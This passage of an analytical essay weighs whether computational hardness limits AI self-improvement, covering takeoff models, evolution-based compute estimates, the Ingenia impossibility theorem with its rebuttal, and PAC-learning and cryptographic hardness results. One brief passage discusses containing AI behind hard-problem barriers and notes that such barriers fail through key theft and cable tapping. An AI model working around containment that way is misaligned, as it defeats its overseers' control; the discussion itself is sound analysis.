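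The difficulty of the travelling salesman problem varies in the same way. Polynomial-time methods can get within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour when the stops are points on a plane. But if the distances are arbitrary numbers in a table, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest, unless P = NP. The tours described above all involve points in space or walking times on real roads, which are far from arbitrary.

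Gwern treats the ways around hardness as independent objections, each enough to defeat the argument. Håstad's theorem shows that they partly depend on each other. Approximation avoids hardness on some problems, but on MAX-3SAT it does no better than guessing unless the formulas also have helpful structure. Real formulas often do, and solvers then satisfy all the clauses, so the theorem doesn't restore the first premise. But whether good-enough solutions are easy to find has to be checked for each problem.

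Cryptography is harder to get around, because even its typical inputs are hard and an almost correct key is normally useless. The remaining option is to change the problem. Gwern points to the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. They describe agents intercepting computers in the post, tapping fibre-optic cables and stealing keys, all of which make the strength of the cipher irrelevant. A commenter on the LessWrong post *10 quick takes about AGI* grants that some ciphers would probably defeat even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would limit it in practice.

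This is a good reply to Adams, who wants to contain AI behind barriers made of hard problems, because such a barrier is only as strong as the people and machines around it. The reply is weaker when the hard problem comes from nature. If an unsolved scientific problem were as hard to solve as a cipher is to break, an AI couldn't steal the answer the way a spy steals a key, because nobody has the answer yet.

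### Faster machines and more copies

Even on a problem that stays hard, one solver can do much better than another. Aaronson points out, in a passage that Gwern quotes, that if P ≠ NP, this limits every ordinary computer and plausibly the human brain as well, so we can't infer from it which is better. To defeat humanity, he argues, robots would only need rules of thumb that are less imperfect than the ones evolution gave us, not an efficient way to solve arbitrary NP problems.

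That answers anyone who thinks hardness keeps machines at or near the human level. Gwern also claims that better code and specialised chips could let an agent solve problems two or ten times as large. This is plausible if the computation needed for a problem of size $n$ grows as $n^2$. If it grows as $2^n$, even a large speed-up adds only a few units to $n$, so the advantage is smallest where hardness is most severe. Gwern also mentions using quantum computers to simulate molecules, but that advantage is of a different kind, because a quantum computer is slower at each operation and would win by scaling better on that particular problem.

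In his reply to Naam, Hertling agrees that there will be no hard takeoff and adds another reason, which is that experiments take time. Suppose the first human-level AI needs 10,000 computers and tests 1,000 ideas for improving itself. If each idea takes 10 hours of training and 2 hours of testing, trying them one at a time takes 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years. Testing ideas in parallel would be faster, but each additional simultaneous test would need another 10,000 computers.

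Hertling expects a "soft takeoff" instead, driven by copying and cheaper hardware. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the AI that first needed 10,000 computers needs about 100 after ten years and one after twenty. He compares this with chess, which a few hundred or a few thousand people play at a very high level, while millions of computers can run the best program. Twenty years after the first human-level AI, there could be a civilisation of them, all running faster than human minds, even if no system had become any cleverer.

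None of this requires solving larger instances of any problem, so Naam's argument doesn't apply. Hertling's numbers also weaken his own concession. After ten years, the original 10,000 computers could run 100 copies of the original AI, and the 1,000 tests would take about five days instead of 1.4 years. That speed-up depends on hardware improving at its old pace, and it disappears if each new generation of AI grows to use all the available hardware.

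### Small advantages

Gwern argues against the fourth and fifth premises without using complexity theory. In a competition, a small difference in performance can decide the outcome. Better routes might cut a shipping company's costs by only 1 or 2%, but its profit margin is just a few per cent of revenue. If the margin is 3%, cutting all costs by 1.5% raises profits by almost half.

Small advantages also add up over repeated contests. Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating was about 2882, and the program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. Under the rating formula, Komodo would score about 94% against Carlsen at his best. If we ignore draws, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. As machines improve, the best human players go from usually winning to almost never winning within a fairly narrow band of ratings. The effects on them needn't be gradual, even though Felten used the steady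 rise of chess ratings to argue that exponential progress in machines can have gradual effects.

Gwern's broadest example is the brain. A human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. Gwern reads the comparison across animals as showing diminishing returns, since each extra neuron seems to add less than the one before. Yet humans control the planet, so returns can diminish and still have huge consequences. This is enough to refute the fourth and fifth premises as general claims.

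Most of these examples involve rivals, though, and the result of a contest depends on the difference between competitors. A chemist who can simulate a molecule with 5% more atoms has no opponent to beat. For AI research, we need to know how much a slightly better researcher speeds up the next discovery, and we can't learn that from chess matches.

### From beating people to speeding up

A critic on LessWrong who sides with Naam makes roughly this complaint about the whole essay. The critic says Gwern gives many reasons to think that AI could outperform humans, or profit from being slightly better than them. But Naam's argument was about AI rapidly and repeatedly improving itself, which doesn't follow from outperforming humans.

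The critic is largely right. The chain of premises ends with "AI will have only small effects", which is a stronger claim than Naam made, so refuting it doesn't refute Naam's weaker claim. Gwern's objection to the fixed budget in Naam's model does apply to the weaker claim, and Gwern also notes that a takeoff can matter without continuing forever, as long as it ends far above the human level. These points show that fast growth is possible, but not that it is likely.

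Other forum users question whether "designing an AI of intelligence $n$" is a well-defined problem. Minimax is a simple method for playing chess that looks ahead through the possible moves and replies. Once someone has invented it, making it look further ahead takes more computation but almost no extra insight. A slightly cleverer person might be only slightly better at chess, yet that small difference could decide whether they invent minimax or never write a chess program at all. If AI research contains many thresholds like this, the effort needed to reach level $n$ won't follow a smooth curve such as $n^2$.

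In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recasts Good's thesis as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can put its cognitive work into more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and each of these produces more cognitive work.

We can express these returns as $k$, the number of further doublings that each doubling of an AI's ability lets it achieve. One initial doubling then leads to $1 + k + k^2 + \dots$ doublings in total. If $k$ is below 1, the sum is $1/(1-k)$, which is 2 when $k = 0.5$ and 10 when $k = 0.9$. If $k$ is 1 or more, there is no limit. Naam's model with a fixed budget is the case $k = 1/p$, where $p$ is the power by which difficulty grows. With $p = 2$, $k$ is 0.5 and growth stops after two doublings, at the level of 4 that his model predicts. Hardness lowers $k$, while more hardware, time and copies raise it.

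Yudkowsky looks for evidence in history, including Moore's law, computer chess and above all human evolution. Natural selection, a slow and unintelligent search, turned a chimpanzee-like ancestor into humans, with brains three or four times as large, in several million years. He sees no sign that each further gain in intelligence took evolution exponentially longer than the last. If a blind search didn't slow down this way over that range, he argues, an intelligent designer shouldn't expect to either.

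The same LessWrong critic replies that difficulty might grow exponentially only at high levels of intelligence, in which case the relative ease of reaching human intelligence is weak evidence about how hard it is to go further. This is a fair objection to extrapolating from evolution, but it also weakens the case for slow growth. If the exponential growth in difficulty begins far above the human level, $k$ could stay above 1 for quite a while before it falls.

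## The case that human-level AI is itself hard to find

Naam, Felten and Gwern mostly argue about what happens once somebody has built an AI that can design AIs. According to two other arguments, reaching that point is itself hard. One, from a mid-2010s LessWrong post, is about designing a general intelligence from scratch. The other, a theorem that a group of cognitive scientists published in 2024, is about training one on examples of human behaviour. If both are right, an intelligence explosion may never start, because nobody will have the human-level system needed to begin it.

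### Cheap to run and hard to find

The LessWrong post presents an idea similar to Kalai's, but about general intelligence as a whole rather than programs that converse as well as a person. Running such an intelligence may take little power, since the human brain uses about 20 watts, but the post argues there is a significant chance that finding the program is intractable.

Treating design as a mathematical problem requires a score for intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one that averages a program's performance over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. Designing an artificial general intelligence (AGI) then means finding a high-scoring program of at most a given length. The author conjectures that the time this takes grows exponentially with that maximum length.

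The author also suggests a measure of how hard a particular program is to find. Consider every program $p$ that prints the AGI's code. Add $p$'s length in bits, $|p|$, to the logarithm of its running time, $T(p)$, and take the smallest total:

$$\min_p \left[\,|p| + \log_2 T(p)\,\right]$$

This total indicates how many steps a blind search would take. There are $2^{100}$ programs of 100 bits, and running each of them for a million steps (about $2^{20}$) takes about $2^{120}$ steps, or $10^{36}$. The exponent 120 is the length plus the logarithm of the running time, and each extra bit doubles the number of steps. The formula counts the running time of the program that prints the AGI's code, so the AGI itself can run fast even if the total is high.

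However, engineers can usually use feedback to guide their search. A lock with 100 dials of ten digits each has $10^{100}$ combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 1,000 tries. Evolution gets feedback of this kind, since an animal with a slightly better brain can leave slightly more offspring. So does gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly making small changes to its parameters that reduce its error. We can't tell from the complexity of the finished program whether a search for it would get enough of this feedback.

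A commenter on the post raised a different problem, about the score. A good stream cipher turns a short key into a long sequence of bits that looks random. The sequence has low complexity on this measure because a short, fast program produces it, but if one-way functions exist, no efficient program can predict it. A theory that counts such sequences as easy patterns therefore seems to require predictions that no efficient program can make. The author answered by comparing the score to an exam, where a question that nobody can answer doesn't change the ranking of the candidates. The score can therefore still be used to compare programs, but low complexity doesn't make a pattern easy to find.

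The post acknowledges that even if the search is exponential, a human-level program might be within reach of practical computers. Ruling this out would require proving a relation between the intelligence score and complexity, then estimating where humans fall on it. Nobody has done either, so the conjecture is closer to an intuition expressed as a formula than to a hardness result.

### Evolution and the luck of observers

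The obvious objection is that evolution found such a program with limited resources and no insight. The post's author replies that we may have been lucky. In an infinite universe, a search with a negligible chance of success still succeeds somewhere, and only the planets where it succeeds have observers. We would therefore find intelligent life on our planet whether it evolves on one suitable planet in ten or one in $10^{100}$.

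This reply can be tested, because luck affects timing. If a step in evolution usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, then on the few planets where it happens in time, it is about equally likely to happen at any point in the time available. So if our evolution included such a step, our ancestors should have spent a long time at the stage just before it. But the most natural place for that step is between chimpanzees and humans, and apes had existed for only about 20 million years when the two lineages split.

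The proposed solution divides intelligence into an easy module, which ordinary natural selection can improve, and a hard module, which contains most of the complexity. In this account, the hard module appeared by luck and replaced a crude version that had done the same job badly. Selection then quickly adapted the easy module to the new hard one, which would explain why humans arrived so suddenly.

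On this account, the wait for the lucky step began when its last prerequisite was in place. The author suggests that this prerequisite was hands, dates them to about 100 million years ago, and expects Earth to have trees for another 600 million years. If the step was equally likely to come at any time in those 700 million years, the chance of its coming in the first 100 million is one in seven, which isn't very surprising. But if the step also needed something like an ape's brain, it came within the first 20 million of 620 million years, and the chance falls to about 3%. The author later called this treatment of selection effects badly oversimplified, but still expected a better one to support the conclusion.

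Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had already analysed the problem in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) and found that the answer depends partly on an unresolved question about how to reason from one's own existence. On one view, we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from all the observers who actually exist. Every observer's planet has produced intelligence, so learning that ours did tells us almost nothing about how hard it was. On a rival view, our existence is itself evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers. If intelligence arises a billion times more often under one hypothesis than another, the odds in favour of the first rise by a factor of a billion, which cancels the selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the objection from luck fails on the second view and is weakened on the first.

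Even on the first view, other animals provide evidence, because the selection effect guarantees intelligence only in our own line of descent. Octopuses evolved their intelligence separately from us, since our last common ancestor was probably a simple worm-like animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. Crows and dolphins also evolved much of their intelligence separately. Any step that required extraordinary luck must therefore have come either before our common ancestors with these animals, as the first neurons may have, or in the gap between these animals and people. That rules out a good deal of the range, though the remaining gap includes language and science.

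Some commenters on the original post reply more simply that even if the first human brain was a fluke, brains now develop from genes reliably, millions of times a year. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, so it fits in about 750 megabytes. Biologists have working copies to study, so they don't need to search blindly through all files of that size, which would be hopeless.

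The post's author agrees, and expects the first superhuman intelligence to come from reverse-engineering the brain, in a government project on the scale of Apollo. The builders could improve or replace the easy module, but they would be stuck with the hard module as evolution left it, so the limit described in the original conjecture would apply to further growth.

*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* gives some formal support to the idea that evolution was lucky. It examines the theory that people make decisions with a collection of simple rules of thumb that suit their environment. It proves that adapting such a collection to a given environment is intractable, and that letting the collection and the environment evolve together doesn't help. But this result is about environments in general, and the ones on Earth may have been easier than most.

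### The cost of repeating evolution

If evolution wasn't especially lucky, its total effort gives a rough upper limit on how hard general intelligence is to find. *10 quick takes about AGI* similarly argues that the necessary algorithms can't be too complicated, because mutation and selection found them. A commenter objects that evolution had a vast amount of computation to work with. The reply is that repeating the process might take planet-sized or even solar-system-sized computers running for a few years, but not galaxy-sized ones. That limit is too high to show whether an ordinary data centre would be enough.

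In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. She assumed that about $10^{21}$ animals with nervous systems were alive at any time, and that the average one computed about as much as a tiny worm, at $10^4$ operations a second. Over roughly a billion years, or more than $10^{16}$ seconds, that comes to about $10^{41}$ operations. Cotra gave this "evolution anchor" a weight of only 10% in her forecast, alongside several much lower estimates.

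The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025. The evolution anchor is 200 trillion times larger. If the biggest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, developers who could only imitate evolution by brute force would need about 24 years to close that gap, and they would probably run out of electricity first.

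The anchor could be too low or too high. It could be too low because it counts the computation in animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate the world they lived in. It also assumes that one planet was enough, which leaves out the selection effect. If intelligence arises on only one planet in a billion, repeating evolution would take an expected $10^{50}$ operations. The anchor could be too high because evolution selected for offspring, and intelligence improved only when it helped. *10 quick takes about AGI* also points to engines and processors, which people designed with far less trial and error than evolution would have needed. I think human design matters most for forecasts, since nobody is proposing to train an AI by repeating animal evolution.

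### The Ingenia theorem

Developers already build AI systems by copying people, using text and other records of behaviour rather than brains. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that this can't lead to human-level AI in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can sample error-free examples of what people do in different situations and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

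Each example pairs a situation $s$, written as $n$ bits, with a behaviour. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains the ones a person might show in situation $s$. Ingenia has to find a program $A$ of at most $K$ bits that satisfies

$$\Pr_{s}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

The fraction on the right is the score for choosing behaviours at random, so $A$ only has to beat chance by $\epsilon(n)$. The learning method only has to succeed with probability at least $\delta(n)$. Both can be small, but they may not shrink faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. With $d = 2$ and situations of 1,000 bits, the method would only have to produce an $A$ that beats chance by one in a million, in one attempt out of a million. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their theorem is that no polynomial-time method solves it.

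The proof translates a known hard problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, into AI-by-Learning. A solver of Perfect-vs-Chance can sample strings of $n$ bits, each labeled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either some efficient program of at most $k$ bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip, and the solver must decide which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are almost as different as they could be.

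Now suppose that Ingenia had a polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set $K = k$.
2. Run the learning method many times and keep every program it produces.
3. Test each program on fresh samples and pick the most accurate one.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin flip, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

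If a perfect program exists, the learning method has a fair chance of finding one that does better than random guessing, and running the method repeatedly makes success nearly certain. For example, a method that works once in 10,000 runs on average has a more than 99% chance of working at least once in 50,000 runs. If no program does better than guessing, the tests will almost certainly show that. The whole procedure would therefore solve, in polynomial time, a problem that Hirahara showed to be intractable. So Ingenia's method can't exist unless a widely believed conjecture about NP is false.

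Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, and that existing systems are at best decoys. They argue that building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because an efficient way to make and join the pieces would be an efficient way to make the whole.

### Which data the proof is about

The mathematician's step in this argument is sound, but Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the argument changes which data the method must learn from. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with examples from human behaviour. In the proof, however, Ingenia's method has to work on whatever strings and labels Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and these can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently.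 A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on those strings.

Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof doesn't depend on what the examples describe, so the same reasoning would show that no efficient method can learn to classify ImageNet, yet neural networks have done this well since 2012. It would also rule out learning to separate dark images from bright ones by their average intensity, a task a beginner could program in a few minutes.

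The proof does establish that no efficient method learns every rule that an efficient program could follow. Theorists have known this in some form since Valiant's work in the 1980s, again assuming standard conjectures. But it doesn't follow that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn, just as the NP-hardness of satisfiability doesn't show that any particular logical formula is hard. Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealised conditions make Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, so real AI must be at least as hard to build. But requiring her method to cope with arbitrary data makes her task harder, possibly enormously so.

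Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and writers mostly produce grammatical sentences. A learning method can have a suitable inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some kinds of rule over others. Image-recognition networks, for example, apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and an argument that no inductive bias suits it.

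One possible repair relies on the fact that people can carry out algorithms, including ones for encryption. If the examples contain only a person's inputs and outputs, learning to predict the outputs could be as hard as breaking the cipher. Guerzhoy doubts that we would learn much from this. People usually need pen and paper for such algorithms, and learning may become much easier if the examples include the intermediate steps. Hiding the steps, or a secret key, makes the task impossible for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. It's also unclear that an AI needs to break a cipher to match a person who only uses one.

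Van Rooij and colleagues do restrict the data to sources that a computer can sample efficiently, and van Rooij has treated this restriction as important. Guerzhoy replies that it still allows many sources that resemble no human, such as one that produces gibberish. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the theorem, accepted his rebuttal for publication in 2026, and van Rooij and colleagues don't seem to have given a detailed public answer. The theorem is still used to support the claim that AI can't realistically scale to human cognition in the foreseeable future, for example in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in a psychology journal that also criticises AI researchers for mistaking artefacts for theories of cognition or even for minds.

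Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is easy to learn. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. That is a fair point against some of the industry's marketing, but a forecast doesn't need such a proof, and people plan for many technologies without one.

### Evolution against the theorem

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) uses evolution to challenge all arguments of this type. Suppose that producing organisms with human-level language is intractable if P ≠ NP. Physical processes on Earth did produce such organisms. So either P = NP, or an exponentially unlikely event happened here, and perhaps a selection effect explains why we see it. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe the unlikely event happened.

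The LessWrong author accepts that human intelligence arose through an unlikely event, so the two arguments in this section depend on each other more than they first seem to. But there is a third possibility, because evolution had to solve only one instance of the problem. That instance may have been easier than the general problem, or it may have taken something like Cotra's $10^{41}$ operations, a huge but not impossible number. Neither case requires P = NP or an unlikely event.

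### Evidence from current systems

Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing AI systems don't meet even the theorem's low standard of beating chance by a small margin. Predicting text is one way to test this, with the preceding words as the situation and the next word as the behaviour. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared language models with people at guessing the next token, a word or part of a word, in text from the web. Even fairly small models did better than the people, whereas random guessing from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would almost never be right.

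No finite test can refute a theorem about what happens as $n$ grows, and language models still make mistakes that no person would make. Van Rooij and colleagues expect stricter tests to keep exposing such differences, and they may be right. But capability growth should be measured by what a system can do, not by how closely it resembles a person. A chess program can win without playing like a human, and a system could do most human work while failing every test of human-likeness.

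The LessWrong author's argument is about ability, so current systems bear on it more directly. In the discussion of the post, the author said that AI programs of the time failed at tasks that need creativity, such as proving theorems. The author also thought that nobody could practically invent the brain's heuristics without copying them from a real one. AI systems have apparently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is hard to reconcile with that expectation. Their developers didn't need to scan a brain or launch a government project.

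But they trained their systems on a huge amount of human writing, which records many of the results of human thought. The author could call this an easy way of copying the brain. On that reading, the conjecture still stands, but only as a claim about designing AI without human examples. It would slow growth only if AI systems run out of useful things to learn from people before they can make progress on their own.

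## Whether one efficient method could learn everything learnable

Under standard conjectures, no efficient method learns every efficiently computable rule. This is the sound part of the Ingenia theorem, and it matters for capability growth because a method that worked on any source of data would remove much of the need for research. Its owner could apply it to chemistry, markets or the design of AI systems without inventing anything new each time. How close anyone can get to such a method depends on a gap between how much data a learner needs and how much searching it must do.

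### Modest data and an enormous search

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the formal definition of PAC learning. A source produces inputs $x$ with a fixed probability distribution $D$ that the learner doesn't know, and a target rule $f$ labels each input 0 or 1. The learner sees $m$ labelled examples and outputs a rule $h$. It PAC-learns a class of rules if, for every $f$ in the class, every $D$, and every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, it achieves

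$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[h(x) \neq f(x)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. An efficient learner does this in polynomial time, and its rule $h$ must also be quick to apply.

Now suppose the learner simply picks any rule from a hypothesis class $H$ that agrees with all its examples. Call a rule bad if its error is above $\varepsilon$. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it agrees with all $m$ with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. That is no more than $\delta$ if

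$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Let $H$ contain every program of 1,000 bits, and let $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both be 0.01. Then $\ln|H|$ is about 693 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 4.6, so roughly 69,800 examples are enough. With 99% confidence, any 1,000-bit program that matches all those examples errs on at most 1% of new inputs. But there are about $10^{301}$ such programs, even though each is only as long as 125 characters of code. A computer testing a billion billion programs every second since the Big Bang would have tested about $4 \times 10^{35}$ of them.

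| Program length | Examples that suffice | Programs to search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | about 7,400 | about $10^{30}$ |
| 1,000 bits | about 69,800 | about $10^{301}$ |
| 10,000 bits | about 693,600 | about $10^{3010}$ |

Making the program ten times longer requires about ten times as much data but raises the number of candidates to the tenth power. Extra confidence also requires little additional data, since cutting $\delta$ from 1% to one in a billion only raises the number of examples from 69,800 to about 71,400.

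The bound also extends to infinite classes, such as rules with continuous parameters, if $\ln|H|$ is replaced with a multiple of the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Aaronson gives the example of rules that answer "yes" exactly when a number lies between two limits. These rules can label any two points in all four ways but can't label three points, in increasing order, yes, no, yes, so their VC dimension is 2.

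Sometimes a learner can avoid the search. Imagine a bank that records 100 yes-or-no facts about each loan applicant and approves those who meet a fixed list of conditions, such as "employed, and no previous default". The bank can require each fact to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so there are $3^{100}$ possible lists, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. The learner starts with all 200 possible conditions, including contradictory pairs. For each approved applicant, it deletes the conditions that the applicant didn't meet. It never deletes a condition on the bank's real list, since every approved applicant met all of those. The final list therefore accepts every approved applicant the learner has seen and no one the bank would reject. About 11,400 examples are enough, so the learner makes fewer than 2.3 million checks.

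Enormous size alone therefore doesn't make a hypothesis class hard to learn. The learner needs structure that lets it rule out vast numbers of candidates at once, and the hardness results describe classes where no efficient algorithm can do that.

### Rules in a required form

A slightly richer class contains rules made of three such lists, where the bank approves anyone who satisfies at least one list. *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (Pitt and Valiant, 1988) proved that, unless every NP problem has an efficient randomised algorithm, no efficient algorithm can learn these rules if it must output its answer as three lists.

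Their proof turns a colouring problem, such as exam timetabling, into a learning problem. Suppose a school must fit its exams into three slots so that no pupil has two exams at once. Deciding whether this is possible is NP-hard in general. In the learning problem, each exam has one yes-or-no fact. Each exam also has an approved example, in which every fact is "yes" except that exam's. Each pair of exams that share a pupil has a rejected example, in which every fact is "yes" except those two exams'.

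If a valid timetable exists, so does a rule that fits these examples. The list for each slot requires "yes" for every exam outside that slot. The approved example for an exam satisfies the list for that exam's slot. A rejected example could satisfy a list only if both its exams were in the same slot, which the timetable rules out. Pitt and Valiant show that, conversely, any fitting rule yields a valid timetable. If $\varepsilon$ is set low enough, a successful learner can't make any mistakes on the examples, so it would have to solve the timetabling problem.

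The same rules become easy to learn if the learner can write its answer in another form. The rule "(a and b) or (c and d)" is equivalent to "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)". In the same way, three lists joined by "or" become one long list in which each item offers up to three alternatives. With 100 facts there are at most $200^3$, or 8 million, items. The learner can treat each item as a single condition and delete any that an approved applicant fails, as before.

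Changing the form saves computation, but the guarantee then requires more examples. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both set to 0.01, the bound gives about 33,000 examples for rules written as three lists and about 555 million for the longer form. Allowing a few extra lists instead doesn't avoid the hard computation. Pitt and Valiant prove that rules with ten lists remain hard to learn even if the answer may contain 17.

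Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved a similar result at around the same time about a neural network with only three nodes. Each node outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Two nodes receive the data, and the third combines their outputs. Deciding whether any choice of weights fits a given set of examples is NP-hard.

This is why people often say that training neural networks is NP-hard, but the result has little bearing on AI progress. It applies when someone must fit that particular network perfectly. A developer can accept some errors or switch to a bigger network, since developers rarely care what form a rule takes as long as it predicts well.

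### Rules in any form

Other results, including Kearns and Valiant's link between learning and breaking RSA, apply even to learners that may output any rule that is quick to use. Anyone can encrypt a message using RSA's public key, but decrypting it efficiently seems to require the private key. If each input is an encrypted random message and its label is the last bit of the original, a small program with the private key built in can compute the labels quickly, so a short and fast rule exists.

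An eavesdropper can produce unlimited training data for this problem by encrypting their own messages. Cryptographers have shown that predicting the last bit of a message noticeably better than chance is enough to recover the rest. If an efficient learner could find any rule that does this, the eavesdropper could use the rule to read other people's messages. So if RSA is secure, no efficient learner exists for any class that includes these decryption rules.

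A more general argument uses pseudorandom functions. Such a function $f_s$ is quick to compute for anyone who knows the secret key $s$. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish it from a function whose outputs are all independent coin flips. Cryptographers can build these functions from any one-way function. Now suppose somebody had an efficient PAC learner for all small circuits, meaning networks of simple logic gates that can carry out any fast program. Given a sealed box that contains either a pseudorandom function or a truly random one, they could find out which as follows:

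1. Feed random inputs into the box and record one output bit for each.
2. Run the learner on these examples with $\varepsilon = 1/4$ to get a rule $h$.
3. Compare $h$ with the box on 1,000 new inputs.

If the box contains a pseudorandom function, a small circuit computes it, so the learner very probably succeeds and $h$ agrees with the box about 750 times or more. If the function is truly random, its values on new inputs are independent of the examples, and $h$ agrees about 500 times. The learner would therefore give an efficient way to tell pseudorandom functions from random ones, which is impossible by definition. Since pseudorandom functions can be built from any one-way function, no such learner exists if one-way functions do.

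A 128-bit key has about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, but with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.01 the bound requires only about 9,300 examples, so lack of data isn't the problem. The learner also gains nothing from giving its answer in a different form or choosing its own inputs, as a scientist does in an experiment. The task is hard for typical keys and random inputs, not just a few awkward cases.

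Theorists would prefer to derive this from P ≠ NP, which is a weaker assumption than the existence of one-way functions, but Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) explain in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* why that is difficult. Theorists have proved that learning can be NP-hard when there are limits on the form of the rule, its length or the number of examples. The result that van Rooij and colleagues used, for instance, limits the length. Without any such limit, the standard kind of proof would have consequences that most complexity theorists find implausible. Some unproved assumption is needed in any case, because most reasonable classes would be efficiently learnable if P = NP, as Pitt and Valiant note.

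### What "no free lunch" adds

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, as another barrier to general learning. According to the theorem, every learning method does equally well on inputs it hasn't seen, when averaged over all possible target rules with equal weight. Suppose each input is three bits, so that there are eight inputs, and a learner has seen the labels for six. Four rules fit those labels, one for each way of labelling the other two inputs, so any guess gets one of the two right on average, the same as a coin flip.

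The theorem shows that no method can learn without some assumption about the source of its data, which is a fair objection to any claim of a learner that assumes nothing. But it applies equally to a learner with unlimited time, so it doesn't bear on how much computation learning requires.

Its average is also dominated by rules that nobody will ever encounter. There are $2^{2^{100}}$ possible rules for labelling inputs of 100 bits but only about $2^{10^9}$ programs of a billion bits, so almost none of the rules can be computed by a program of that size. The cryptographic results are more informative because they apply even when the data is known to come from a short, fast rule.

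### Universal methods and their cost

Suppose some program does generate the data. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a way to predict any such source. His method gives every program $p$ a weight of $2^{-|p|}$, where $|p|$ is its length in bits, and discards the programs that disagree with the observations so far. It then predicts by a weighted vote among the rest. If a surviving 10-bit program predicts a 1 and a surviving 20-bit program predicts a 0, the shorter one has 1,024 times the weight.

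If a 1,000-bit program generates a sequence of bits without any randomness, this method, called universal induction, is guaranteed to make at most 1,000 mistakes in predicting it, however long the sequence. Each time the weighted vote is wrong, the new observation eliminates programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. Under a standard way of encoding programs, the weights sum to at most 1 at the start, and the program generating the sequence keeps its weight of $2^{-1000}$ throughout, so the total can halve at most 1,000 times.

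But no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, because no algorithm can always tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce the required output. Solomonoff knew this and suggested instead using the length of the shortest program that finishes within a time limit, a measure now called time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity.

Levin search, which Leonid Levin proposed in 1973, is a universal method that computers can run. It applies to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, including finding a rule that fits a set of examples. It runs all programs side by side, gives each program $p$ of length $|p|$ bits a share $2^{-|p|}$ of the time, and stops when one outputs a correct solution. If some program $p$ solves the problem in $T$ steps, Levin search takes at most about $2^{|p|} \times T$ steps.

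Since $2^{|p|}$ doesn't depend on the size of the instance, Levin search is as fast as the best possible program up to a constant factor. If P = NP, it already finds a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula in polynomial time. But the constant is enormous. Levin search would eventually find the deletion method for the bank's rules, but if that method takes 300 bits to write down, the search would take about $2^{300}$, or $10^{90}$, times as long as running the method directly. People can avoid this slowdown by using knowledge they already have.

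Marcus Hutter extended universal induction from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, weights every computable environment by the length of its program and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so Hutter also defined AIXI-tl, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps to choose an action. It first searches for proofs that these programs don't overestimate their future reward. Then, at each turn, it runs all the programs that passed and takes the action chosen by the one whose estimate is highest. It does at least as well as any program within these limits that has a short enough proof. However, each turn takes about $t \times 2^l$ steps, so with $l = 1{,}000$, choosing a single action takes about $10^{301}$ times as many steps as running one of the programs.

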